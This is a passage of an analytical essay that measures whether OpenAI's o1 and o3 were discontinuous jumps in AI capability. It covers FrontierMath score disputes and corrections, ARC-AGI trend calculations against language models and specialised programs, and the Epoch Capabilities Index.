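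The choice of problems explains at most part of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores. Epoch thinks OpenAI may have used the 180-problem version, whereas Epoch's own tests used 290. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If those problems stayed in the larger set and o3 failed every new one, it would still have scored 15.6%. By the same reasoning, o3-mini would have scored about 20%, not 11%. OpenAI may not have used the 180 problems for o3-preview, though. No whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives 25.2%, so the figure was either an average over several runs or came from another set.

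Access to tools alone doesn't explain the gap either. OpenAI told o3-mini to use Python in the test where it scored 32%, but Epoch AI's scaffold also lets models run Python. OpenAI may have had a better way of using the tool, but it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check.

The difference between o3-preview and the released o3 could explain some of the drop from 25% to 10%. A commenter on the olympiad medallist's essay guessed that the o3-mini results OpenAI reported came from its best internal version.

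The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI used more computation. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied to the same essay that OpenAI had let its models reason for far longer than users could. Chen had also said in December that o3 reached 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI set a much stricter limit, which was about 100,000 tokens per problem in April 2025. That figure is inferred from the current limit of 1 million, which Epoch AI set in November 2025 through a tenfold increase, after models had increasingly been running out of tokens.

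OpenAI's December chart also had a second, lower bar for o3. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, notes that this bar matched Epoch AI's later result of about 10%. Sources differ on what the two bars represent. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* took them to be 6 attempts per problem and the best of 1,000, while Interconnects' reading of OpenAI's charts suggests single attempts and a majority vote among 64. On either reading, the 25.2% is not a single-sample score.

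Repeated attempts can raise a FrontierMath score substantially. From 32 runs of GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated that the model would solve fewer than half the problems however many times it tried, compared with about a quarter in a single run. That estimate counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. In practice, a model also has to pick the right answer from its attempts, so the gain would usually be smaller.

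### The count with the lower score

If 10% is the fairer figure for o3-preview, it beat the old record by 8 points. That gain equals more than ten years of prior progress only if scores had been rising by less than 0.8 points a year, instead of 2.3. Measured from GPT-4, the lead is then 5.7 years instead of 17.1. For the lead to exceed ten years, the trend would have to start before about February 2022, assuming a model from that date would have scored 0%.

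The released o3 scored 10% in Epoch AI's tests, which was not a record. o3-mini had already scored 11%, and o4-mini, released on the same day as o3, scored between 15% and 19% depending on its settings. The difference between 10% and 11% is well within the margin of error, but even a tie with o3-mini would not have been a new record. AI Impacts' method would therefore find no discontinuity for the released o3.

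### What 25% of the problems meant

Even people who knew the benchmark well misjudged the December score. Glazer said the next day that he expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, which had scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's tests, was worse at competition problems than the paper's author had been in ninth grade. He used the ordinary chat version, which had much less time to think than the version OpenAI tested. He also suspected that FrontierMath requires less ingenuity than its subject matter suggests, because every problem must end in an answer a computer can check, while most mathematicians spend their time on proofs.

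FrontierMath's problems also vary widely in difficulty. According to Glazer, about 40% of the problems that models had solved by December 2024 were in Tier 1, the easiest, 50% were in Tier 2 and 10% were in Tier 3. He said that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, relied on shortcuts instead of real understanding. The first 25 percentage points may therefore have been much easier to gain than the next 25.

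### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owned most of it, but the public learned of its support only on the day of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the support, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them.

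OpenAI's access to the problems is a more serious concern than its funding. It had the statements and solutions of many problems before it announced o3's score, so it could have trained a model on them. The funding does not by itself make the score wrong. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, and it found that o3 scored 10%, which was embarrassing for OpenAI.

OpenAI promised Epoch AI verbally that it would not train on the FrontierMath problems. Commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that drew attention to OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI, urged Epoch AI to get that promise in writing. OpenAI staff said the company had neither trained o1 or o3 on FrontierMath nor used it to guide their development, but outsiders can't verify this. Critics also pointed out that a company could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still benefit from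 them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

To allow a proper check of OpenAI's figure, Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, though OpenAI would still see the questions. This held-out set was unfinished in January 2025, when Glazer said he believed the figure but Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on those problems. The set is separate from the 290 problems that Epoch AI calls "private", which are hidden from the public, although OpenAI has access to most of them.

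Two later results make large-scale training on the problems less likely. Released o3 scored only about 10% on problems that OpenAI mostly had, although this is weak evidence about o3-preview, a different model. The second result comes from Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that Epoch AI added in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and that Epoch AI held out the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). These numbers are too small to prove much, but a model trained on the answers would be expected to do better on the problems OpenAI had.

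### The 2026 correction

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had an error. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 repaired problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

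A model that solves a faulty problem correctly can still receive no credit, which probably lowered every score from 2024 and 2025. Before the correction, Epoch AI had found that 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one of its runs of any model. Of the original problems, 58% had no listed error (calculated). The two figures may be close partly by coincidence, because some errors still leave it possible to give the answer marked as correct.

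The errors lowered some scores proportionally more than others. If they had lowered all scores by the same proportion, the number of years would not change, because the gain and the prior rate would shrink together. Epoch AI's *o3* gives the released o3 a score of 33%, apparently on the corrected Tiers 1–3, compared with about 10% in April 2025. If the repairs alone caused this rise, o3 must have solved more than half of the repaired problems but less than a fifth of those that needed no repair (arithmetic). The larger token limit probably accounts for some of the increase.

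The same page gives 15% for the version of o1 released on 17 December 2024. Epoch AI has therefore measured both models under more similar conditions than OpenAI's chart offered. If GPT-4 would have scored 0% on the corrected problems, the record rose by 8.5 points a year up to o1, and the released o3 was

(33 − 15) / 8.5 − 0.33 = 1.8 years ahead (arithmetic)

A lead of more than ten years would be possible only if GPT-4 had solved about 12% of the corrected problems, which is hard to believe of a model that solved 1% of the mock AIME papers. Including o3-mini, which came out between o1 and o3, could only reduce o3's gain. So if there was a large jump on FrontierMath, much of it probably came with o1. The original o3-preview might have scored well above 33%, but it has no score on the corrected problems.

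### FrontierMath scores since o3

For at least nine months, OpenAI's 25.2% was higher than any score Epoch AI measured itself. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the best score in September 2025 was GPT-5's 24.83%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 38% on Tiers 1–3 that November, after Epoch AI raised the token limit. Scores rose again when Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems, although Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected leaderboards in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

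Tier 4 scores have climbed even faster. On the original problems, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% in a single run, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 19%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports 48% for a system with no limit on tokens or model calls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 98% for the model of that name. The corrected set has 41 unpublished problems, so the model solved 40 of them. Epoch AI had found errors in 19 of the original 50 problems, so a score that high might have been impossible before the correction, even for a model that solved every problem correctly.

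## How many years was o3's ARC-AGI score, and compared with which systems?

On 20 December 2024, o3-preview solved 75.7% of a hidden set of 100 ARC-AGI puzzles. In ARC Prize's announcement, François Chollet compared this with the slow progress of earlier language models, which had taken four years to go from 0% (GPT-3, in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, in 2024). That is 1.25 points a year. GPT-4o came out 0.6 years before the announcement, so

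discontinuity size = (75.7 − 5) / 1.25 − 0.6 = 56 years (arithmetic)

However, programs written specifically for these puzzles had already reached about 56%, and o3-preview was only about two years ahead of their trend. The choice of comparison systems matters more here than on AIME or FrontierMath, because specialists had been working on ARC-AGI for years while language models could solve hardly any of the puzzles.

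### Four sets of puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles in four sets, and scores on different sets aren't interchangeable. The training set has 400 public puzzles for practice. The public evaluation set has another 400 that developers can use to check their programs, but the answers are online. Competition organisers rank entries on a private set of 100 puzzles, and entries must run on the competition's servers without internet access. Commercial models run only on their developers' computers, so in mid-2024 ARC Prize added a semi-private set of 100 puzzles to test them. Those computers receive the puzzles during testing, so there is some risk of a leak.

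| System | Date | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | 2020 | – | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – | – |
| MindsAI and Team SM (tied) | 2023 | – | – | 30% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9% | 5% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 21% | 14% | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 21% | 18% | – |
| MindsAI | Late 2024 | – | – | 55.5% |
| The ARChitects | Late 2024 | – | 56% | 53.5% |
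| MIT and Cornell | December 2024 | 62.8% | 47.5% | – |
| Jeremy Berman | December 2024 | 58.5% | 53.6% | – |
| o1, high setting | December 2024 | – | 32% or 35% | – |
| o3-preview, six attempts | 20 December 2024 | 82.8% | 75.7% | – |
| Released o3, low and medium settings | April 2025 | – | 41% and 53% | – |

The scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports the semi-private scores for Icecuber and the ARChitects.

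Every system in the table with both a public and a semi-private score did better on the public evaluation set, by between 3 and 15 points. The private and semi-private sets seem much closer in difficulty. Icecuber and the ARChitects have scores on both, which differ by at most three points for each system, and one did better on the private set while the other did better on the semi-private set. So it is reasonable to compare o3-preview's semi-private score with private scores if no better figure exists, but not with public scores.

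People have confused ARC-AGI's public and private sets before. According to *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, a widely shared thread in June 2024 claimed that Ryan Greenblatt's GPT-4o system had beaten the 34% record by scoring 51%. The record was on the private set, while Greenblatt's score was on the public one.

### Conventional language models

Chollet's comparison covers only OpenAI's models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a conventional language model, five weeks after GPT-4o, and it scored 14% on the semi-private set. If the trend runs from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prior rate is 3.5 points a year and o3-preview was

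(75.7 − 14) / 3.5 − 0.5 = 17.1 years ahead (arithmetic)

Adding one competitor's model removes more than two thirds of the 56 years. It also makes o1-preview's 18% look unremarkable, since that was four points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 0.9 years ahead of the same trend (arithmetic). Most of the leap on ARC-AGI came after o1, whereas the leap on AIME came with it.

Both calculations mix scores from two sets of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-3's 0% for the public evaluation set, and the semi-private set didn't yet exist. This probably matters little, since a model that solves none of the easier public puzzles would be unlikely to solve many of the harder semi-private ones. Using public scores throughout puts o3-preview 32.2 years ahead of the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 11.3 years ahead of the trend from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (arithmetic).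 These leads are shorter because models had already improved more on the public puzzles by 2024. The newer models may also have seen some of the public answers online, which would make that earlier progress look faster than it was.

The starting point matters as much as the choice of set. Interconnects reproduces a list by Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize, that gives GPT-4 a score of 2%. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the trend to GPT-4o rises by 2.6 points a year, which gives o3 a lead of 26.9 years. The trend to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 9.4 points a year, which reduces the lead to 6.0 years (arithmetic). For o3 to lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet by ten years, the trend would have to rise by 5.9 points a year (61.7 / 10.5). Conventional models improved more slowly than that from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but faster from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

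These counts estimate how long conventional models would have needed to reach 75.7% at the same pace of improvement. They are a sensible measure of what OpenAI's new methods added, and later results suggest that the slow pace was real. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the ARC Prize Foundation's third benchmark, reports that the newest conventional models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But the counts don't measure how surprising the score was for AI as a whole.

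### o1 as the last record

The full o1 had been available for 15 days when OpenAI previewed o3. Knoop's list gives o1 32% at the high reasoning setting. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives 35% for the high setting, 31% for medium and 20.5% for low, all on the semi-private set.

With o1's 32% as the last record and GPT-3 to GPT-4o still defining the old pace,

(75.7 − 32) / 1.25 − 0.04 = 34.9 years (arithmetic)

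If o1 scored 35%, o3-preview's improvement over o1 equals 32.5 years of progress at the pace before reasoning models.

AI Impacts' method would include o1 in the prior rate. The record then rises from 0% to 32% in four and a half years, or 7.1 points a year, which puts o3-preview 6.1 years ahead (arithmetic). Including o1 makes the earlier trend more than five times as steep, because the 27-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 took just over half a year. If AI Impacts had instead immediately adopted the pace between those two models, about 48 points a year, the lead would have been 0.9 years (arithmetic).

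Knoop also gives roughly 50% for o1 Pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation. If that was the previous record, o3's lead works out to 20.5 years at the old rate of progress, or 2.3 years at a rate that includes o1 Pro. The 50% is uncertain because Chollet and colleagues later reported 23.3% for o1-pro, although they tested it at its low setting.

### Programs built for the puzzles

Icecuber won the first ARC-AGI competition in 2020 with 20% on the private set. It used program search, trying many combinations of hand-written grid operations until one turned every example input into the correct output. Program search dominated for the next three years. The private-set record had risen to 30% by the end of the 2023 competition, according to ARC Prize, and was 34% when the 2024 competition opened in June (ARC Prize, *3-Month Update*, 2024).

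The record then rose by more than 20 points in a few months. The 2024 competition offered over $1 million in prizes and attracted 1,430 teams. A team called MindsAI reached 55.5% but did not publish its code, so the first prize went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%. ARC Prize (2024) lists the other four winners' scores as 40%, 40%, 37% and 37%. No team reached the 85% required for the grand prize.

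The most successful new technique was test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the program briefly retrains a neural network on that puzzle's examples, usually after making extra ones from them, for instance by rotating the grids. A team at MIT found that test-time training made accuracy up to six times that of a model trained on ARC puzzles only in advance. The team's system, combined with work from Cornell, solved 47.5% of the semi-private puzzles.

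ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a different approach by Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur. His system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write up to 500 small Python programs for each puzzle. It tested the programs on the puzzle's examples, kept the best and used Claude to write variations on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained as a reasoning model, scored 14% by itself and 53.6% inside this system. ARC Prize published the result two days before o3-preview's.

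Both Icecuber and the ARChitects have semi-private scores, so this comparison doesn't need to mix sets. The record rose from 17% to 56% in about four and a half years, or 8.7 points a year. o3-preview was therefore

(75.7 − 56) / 8.7 − 0.1 = 2.2 years ahead (arithmetic)

The lead would be more than ten years only if the record had been rising by less than 2 points a year, and it had been rising more than four times as fast. The test had only 100 puzzles, but the resulting uncertainty doesn't change this conclusion. The standard error of the 19.7-point gain is about 6.6 points if the two scores are independent, and changing the gain by that much gives a calculated lead of 1.4 or 2.9 years.

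The timing of the competition matters more. o3-preview's lead over specialised programs is short partly because those programs had just made a large jump. Between 2020 and June 2024, the private record rose by 14 points, or about 3.5 a year. At that pace, MindsAI's 55.5% was 5.7 years ahead of the trend. o3-preview was 11.4 years ahead of the same trend, though this calculation compares a semi-private score with private ones.

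The private-set records could be somewhat inflated. The organisers had used the same 100 puzzles since 2020 and returned about 10,000 scores to competitors, who could have used those scores to tune their programs to the set without seeing the puzzles. But the ARChitects did slightly better on the semi-private set than on the private one, so such tuning probably didn't raise their private-set score much.

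ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of Kaggle competition programs could score 81% on the private set. If that ensemble counts as a single system, o3-preview's 75.7% was not a record. But combining entries also raises the earlier record. In the 2020 competition, the best single entry, Icecuber's, solved only 20% of the private puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49%. Nobody could have submitted that combination, because it assumes someone knows which program is right on each puzzle. If the 81% depends on the same assumption, it shows which puzzles existing methods could solve but not what a working system could score.

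AI Impacts usually compares a new result with the best earlier one of any kind. For ARC-AGI, this measures how surprising it was that a computer could solve three quarters of the puzzles at the end of 2024, and two years is a reasonable estimate. However, a specialised program can match a language model's score without having any of its other abilities. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle-solving network with only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than the released o3 at its low setting.

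### OpenAI's use of ARC puzzles in training

OpenAI trained o3-preview on 300 puzzles, or 75% of the public training set, which is meant for practice and is separate from the test puzzles. Competitors also trained on this set, and some used many more puzzles. The MIT and Cornell system learned from 400,000 computer-generated ones. The training therefore gave o3-preview no unusual advantage over the specialised programs.

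o3's ARC training matters more in a comparison with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers are not known to have prepared for ARC-AGI. Some of o3's 56-year lead over the trend to GPT-4o, or its 17-year lead over the trend to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may come from that training instead of general improvement. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the training when it announced the result, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much. The training would have to account for 25 of o3's 75.7 points for the lead over the Claude 3.5 Sonnet trend to fall below ten years, and for 57 points for the lead over the GPT-4o trend to do so (our calculations).

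*Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, argues that heavy preparation defeats part of the benchmark's purpose. Chollet intended ARC-AGI for systems with little or no practice on such puzzles, so the winning competition programs also disappointed her. She draws an analogy to a neural network that learned to play the video game *Breakout* very well but did far worse after researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. A high score doesn't show whether a system has learned the general idea or something narrower that happens to work on the test.

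### The released o3

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so the score could have been as high as 60%. At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize did not treat this as a valid score because the puzzles o3 finished were mostly the easier ones.

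OpenAI stated that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, including those in the training set. The drop from 75.7% to 53% does not isolate the effect of that training, because the released model was also smaller and used less computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

The table below gives the counts for both versions of o3. The last two columns leave out o3-preview, because the released o3 could not set a record if o3-preview's 75.7% were included. All leads are calculated and given in percentage points.

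| Trend before o3 | Prior rate, in points a year | o3-preview, 75.7% | Released o3, 53% | Released o3, 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4o | 1.25 | 56.0 years | 37.5 years | 27.9 years |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.6 | 26.9 years | 17.7 years | 13.1 years |
| GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.5 | 17.1 years | 10.3 years | 6.9 years |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.4 | 6.0 years | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
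| o1 as last record, GPT-3 to GPT-4o rate | 1.25 | 34.9 years | 16.4 years | 6.8 years |
| GPT-3 to o1 | 7.1 | 6.1 years | 2.6 years | 0.9 years |
| Any program, Icecuber to the ARChitects | 8.7 | 2.2 years | No record | No record |

The released o3 still made a large jump over conventional models without direct ARC training, but it made no jump when compared with all programs. Even a score of 60% would only have matched the trend (arithmetic).

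Most of the long leads also depend on measuring progress in percentage points. On a log-odds scale, o3-preview's lead over the trend to GPT-4o falls from 26.9 years to 4.4, and its lead over the trend to Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from 6.0 to 1.3. Both log-odds trends start with GPT-4's 2%, because GPT-3's 0% has no log-odds. The lead over all programs hardly changes, from 2.2 years to 2.1, because the specialised programs' scores of 17% and 56% were far enough from both ends of the scale for the two methods to agree. All these leads are calculated from the scores. GPT-4's 2% is two puzzles out of 100, which is too few to support a precise count of years on either scale.

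### Harder puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of coloured grids, but a puzzle may combine several rules, require steps in a particular order, or have a rule that changes with context. The designers also tried to exclude puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of combinations. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the final test sets. People averaged about 60%, according to The Decoder.

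On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored about 3% at its medium setting and 2% at low. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported at the benchmark's launch an estimated 4% for the cheaper configuration of o3-preview. Chollet and colleagues generally disregard scores below 5% on this benchmark, because a system can reach them with crude rules that happen to fit a few puzzles. The jump on ARC-AGI-1 therefore did not measurably carry over to the harder puzzles.

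This doesn't prove that o3 had learned only the old puzzles. The ARChitects' program scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Icecuber 1.6%, so their 39-point gap on ARC-AGI-1 shrank to less than one point. ARC-AGI-2 was too hard to distinguish between any of the systems of early 2025, even those of very different ability. The o3 results are good evidence against Chollet's description of o3-preview as "arguably approaching human-level performance" on this kind of task, but weak evidence about how far o3 had advanced beyond GPT-4o.

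Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. By November 2025, the best competition entry had reached 24% on the private set. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% when run inside a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly checked and revised the model's answers. Without that system, Gemini 3 Pro scored 28 points higher than the released o3 had about seven months earlier, which works out to 48 points a year. Conventional models had gained five points in four years on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

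Some of this progress may be specific to ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a grid by the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor colours.

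ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small game-like environments. The system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. It scores higher if it needs fewer moves. People could solve all the environments, while the best AI systems scored below 1% at launch.

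## Does the jump appear on scales that combine many benchmarks?

On single tests, o1 and o3 were from less than a year to more than 50 years ahead of the earlier trend. Much of that range comes from tests on which most earlier models scored close to 0%. A scale that combines many tests into one score per model largely avoids this problem, because it includes easy tests that distinguish weak models as well as hard ones that distinguish strong models. On one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o1-mini was one to two years ahead of the trend. Yearly progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in 2024, although it is unclear whether that began with o1.

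### How many tests become one scale

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for comparing students who sat different exams. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and on two properties of the question. One is its difficulty. The other is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it:

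probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer fits the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together to match the observed results as closely as possible. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks.

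Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same curve to whole benchmarks, since results for individual questions are often unavailable. The ECI uses their approach, and Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as its inputs. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which plays the role of discrimination. Rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of the expected score equal α(C − D). The ECI is therefore a kind of pooled log-odds scale, and its results should be closer to the log-odds counts for AIME than to the much longer counts in percentage points.

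The steeper a test's slope, the more its score rises when a model near its difficulty improves. Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but that their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The gain from each additional ECI point also depends on the starting level. At GPT-4o's ECI of 128.80, one more point adds about 0.6 percentage points on ARC-AGI, compared with about 5 near the middle of the curve. Applying the formula gives ARC-AGI scores of 3% for GPT-4o, 36% for o1 and 59% for the released o3. The measured scores were 5%, 32% to 35%, and 53%. This isn't an independent test of the formula, because ARC-AGI is one of the benchmarks used to estimate it. But the curve does explain why progress on ARC-AGI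 looked so slow before o1, since the earlier models were on its flat part.

The units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. This doesn't affect a count of years, because the units cancel. The spacing between scores is harder to justify. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that the spacing depends on the assumptions of the model used to compute the scores, as it does for IQ. If equal steps on the ECI aren't equal amounts of progress, the count of years is distorted.

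### The count on the ECI

Epoch AI published the scores below in September 2026. The last two columns give each model's lead over the trend before reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the last record in that trend.

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval | Lead at 3.0 points a year (arithmetic) | Lead at 6 points a year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 120.78–130.06 | – | – |
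| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | fixed | – | – |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | 2.0 years | 0.9 years |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 3.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Released o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

The rate of 3.0 comes from AI Impacts' endpoint method:

prior rate = (130.00 − 126.19) / 1.27 = 3.0 points a year

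discontinuity size = (136.64 − 130.00) / 3.0 − 0.23 = 2.0 years (arithmetic)

The ECI has no maximum score, so a ten-year jump was possible on it, unlike on AIME for o3. To make that jump, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161, which no model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

The rate of 6 is the slope of a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the record scores of non-reasoning models. It is twice as high because the line covers a longer period, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and conventional models improved quickly towards the end of it. Fitting a line instead of using endpoints makes little difference. The endpoints GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 give 5.8 points a year, while a line through only the five records before o1-mini rises by 2.3 (arithmetic).

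The 2.0-year lead better measures how surprising o1-mini was at the time, because GPT-4.5 came out five months later and couldn't have been used to predict it. The 0.9-year lead is closer to an estimate of what reasoning added, because it uses what conventional models went on to achieve.

The published intervals make both figures very uncertain. Varying only o1-mini's score within its interval gives a lead of 0.8 to 2.4 years at the lower rate and 0.3 to 1.1 years at the higher one. The uncertainty in GPT-4's score matters more. At the bottom of its interval, the prior rate is 7.3 points a year and the lead is 0.7 years. At the top, GPT-4 is slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there is no prior progress to measure the lead against. The lead exceeds ten years only if GPT-4's score is at least 129.2, which is within its interval.

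The ECI score for the March version of GPT-4 seems implausibly high. GPT-4 solved 2% of ARC-AGI puzzles, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of only 121.92. If the March version had that same score, the prior rate would be 6.4 points a year and the lead would be 0.8 years (arithmetic). So the difference between one year and two may come from overestimating one old model's score.

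Other versions of the scale give similar results. o1-mini is 1.9 years ahead on the scores in Ho and colleagues' original paper, and 1.7 years ahead on an earlier edition of the ECI. That edition also includes GPT-3.5, from March 2022. Starting from GPT-3.5 raises the prior rate to 5.0 points a year and reduces the lead to about one year (all figures calculated from the scores). On AIME, an earlier starting point lowered the prior rate and increased the lead.

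o1-mini wasn't even a clear outlier. Epoch AI calculated a range in which the next record by a non-reasoning model should fall nine times out of ten, and in mid-September 2024 this ran from about 127 to 138. o1-mini's 136.64 is inside it. The full o1 is above the range for December, which ended at about 139, and so is the whole of o1's own interval.

The table's leads for o1 and o3 assume that the old trend still applied after o1-mini. AI Impacts would at least include the earlier reasoning models when averaging the rate of progress. The released o3 beat the previous record, held by Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 2.4 ECI points. At the average rate since GPT-4 of 9.0 points a year, that is a lead of 0.2 years (arithmetic). o3-preview has no ECI score.

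### A step, a steeper line or both

A lead of one or two years could be a one-off step or the beginning of faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time), a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML.

The mathematics index is the closest to the tests in the previous sections. It combines results on individual questions from Mock AIME, MATH Level 5 and every tier of FrontierMath with further results from MathArena. It uses the question-level formula above.

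For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight possible shapes for the trend:

- one straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest;
- a line with a single break, if the data justified one;
- five curves that accelerate smoothly, including an exponential and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, predicted the later ones, then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average prediction error over the following six months.

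On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. In the September 2026 data, the reasoning line was at 137.3 on the day o1-mini came out, and the other line was at 132.6. This gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line also rises by 14 points a year instead of 6, so within about seven months the steeper slope had added as much as the initial step (arithmetic).

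The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a step. Several smooth curves, which have no step, predicted nearly as well as the two-line model on each measure, even though the two-line model had the advantage of Epoch AI's labels for which models were reasoning models. The departure from the old trend was also modest at first. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, it only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

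### Tests with little or no gain

On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best, so there was no sign of acceleration. Models have five attempts to submit working code for each task and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

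Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) compares reasoning models with similar conventional ones on many benchmarks. It found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning barely helped on a test of creative fiction or on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

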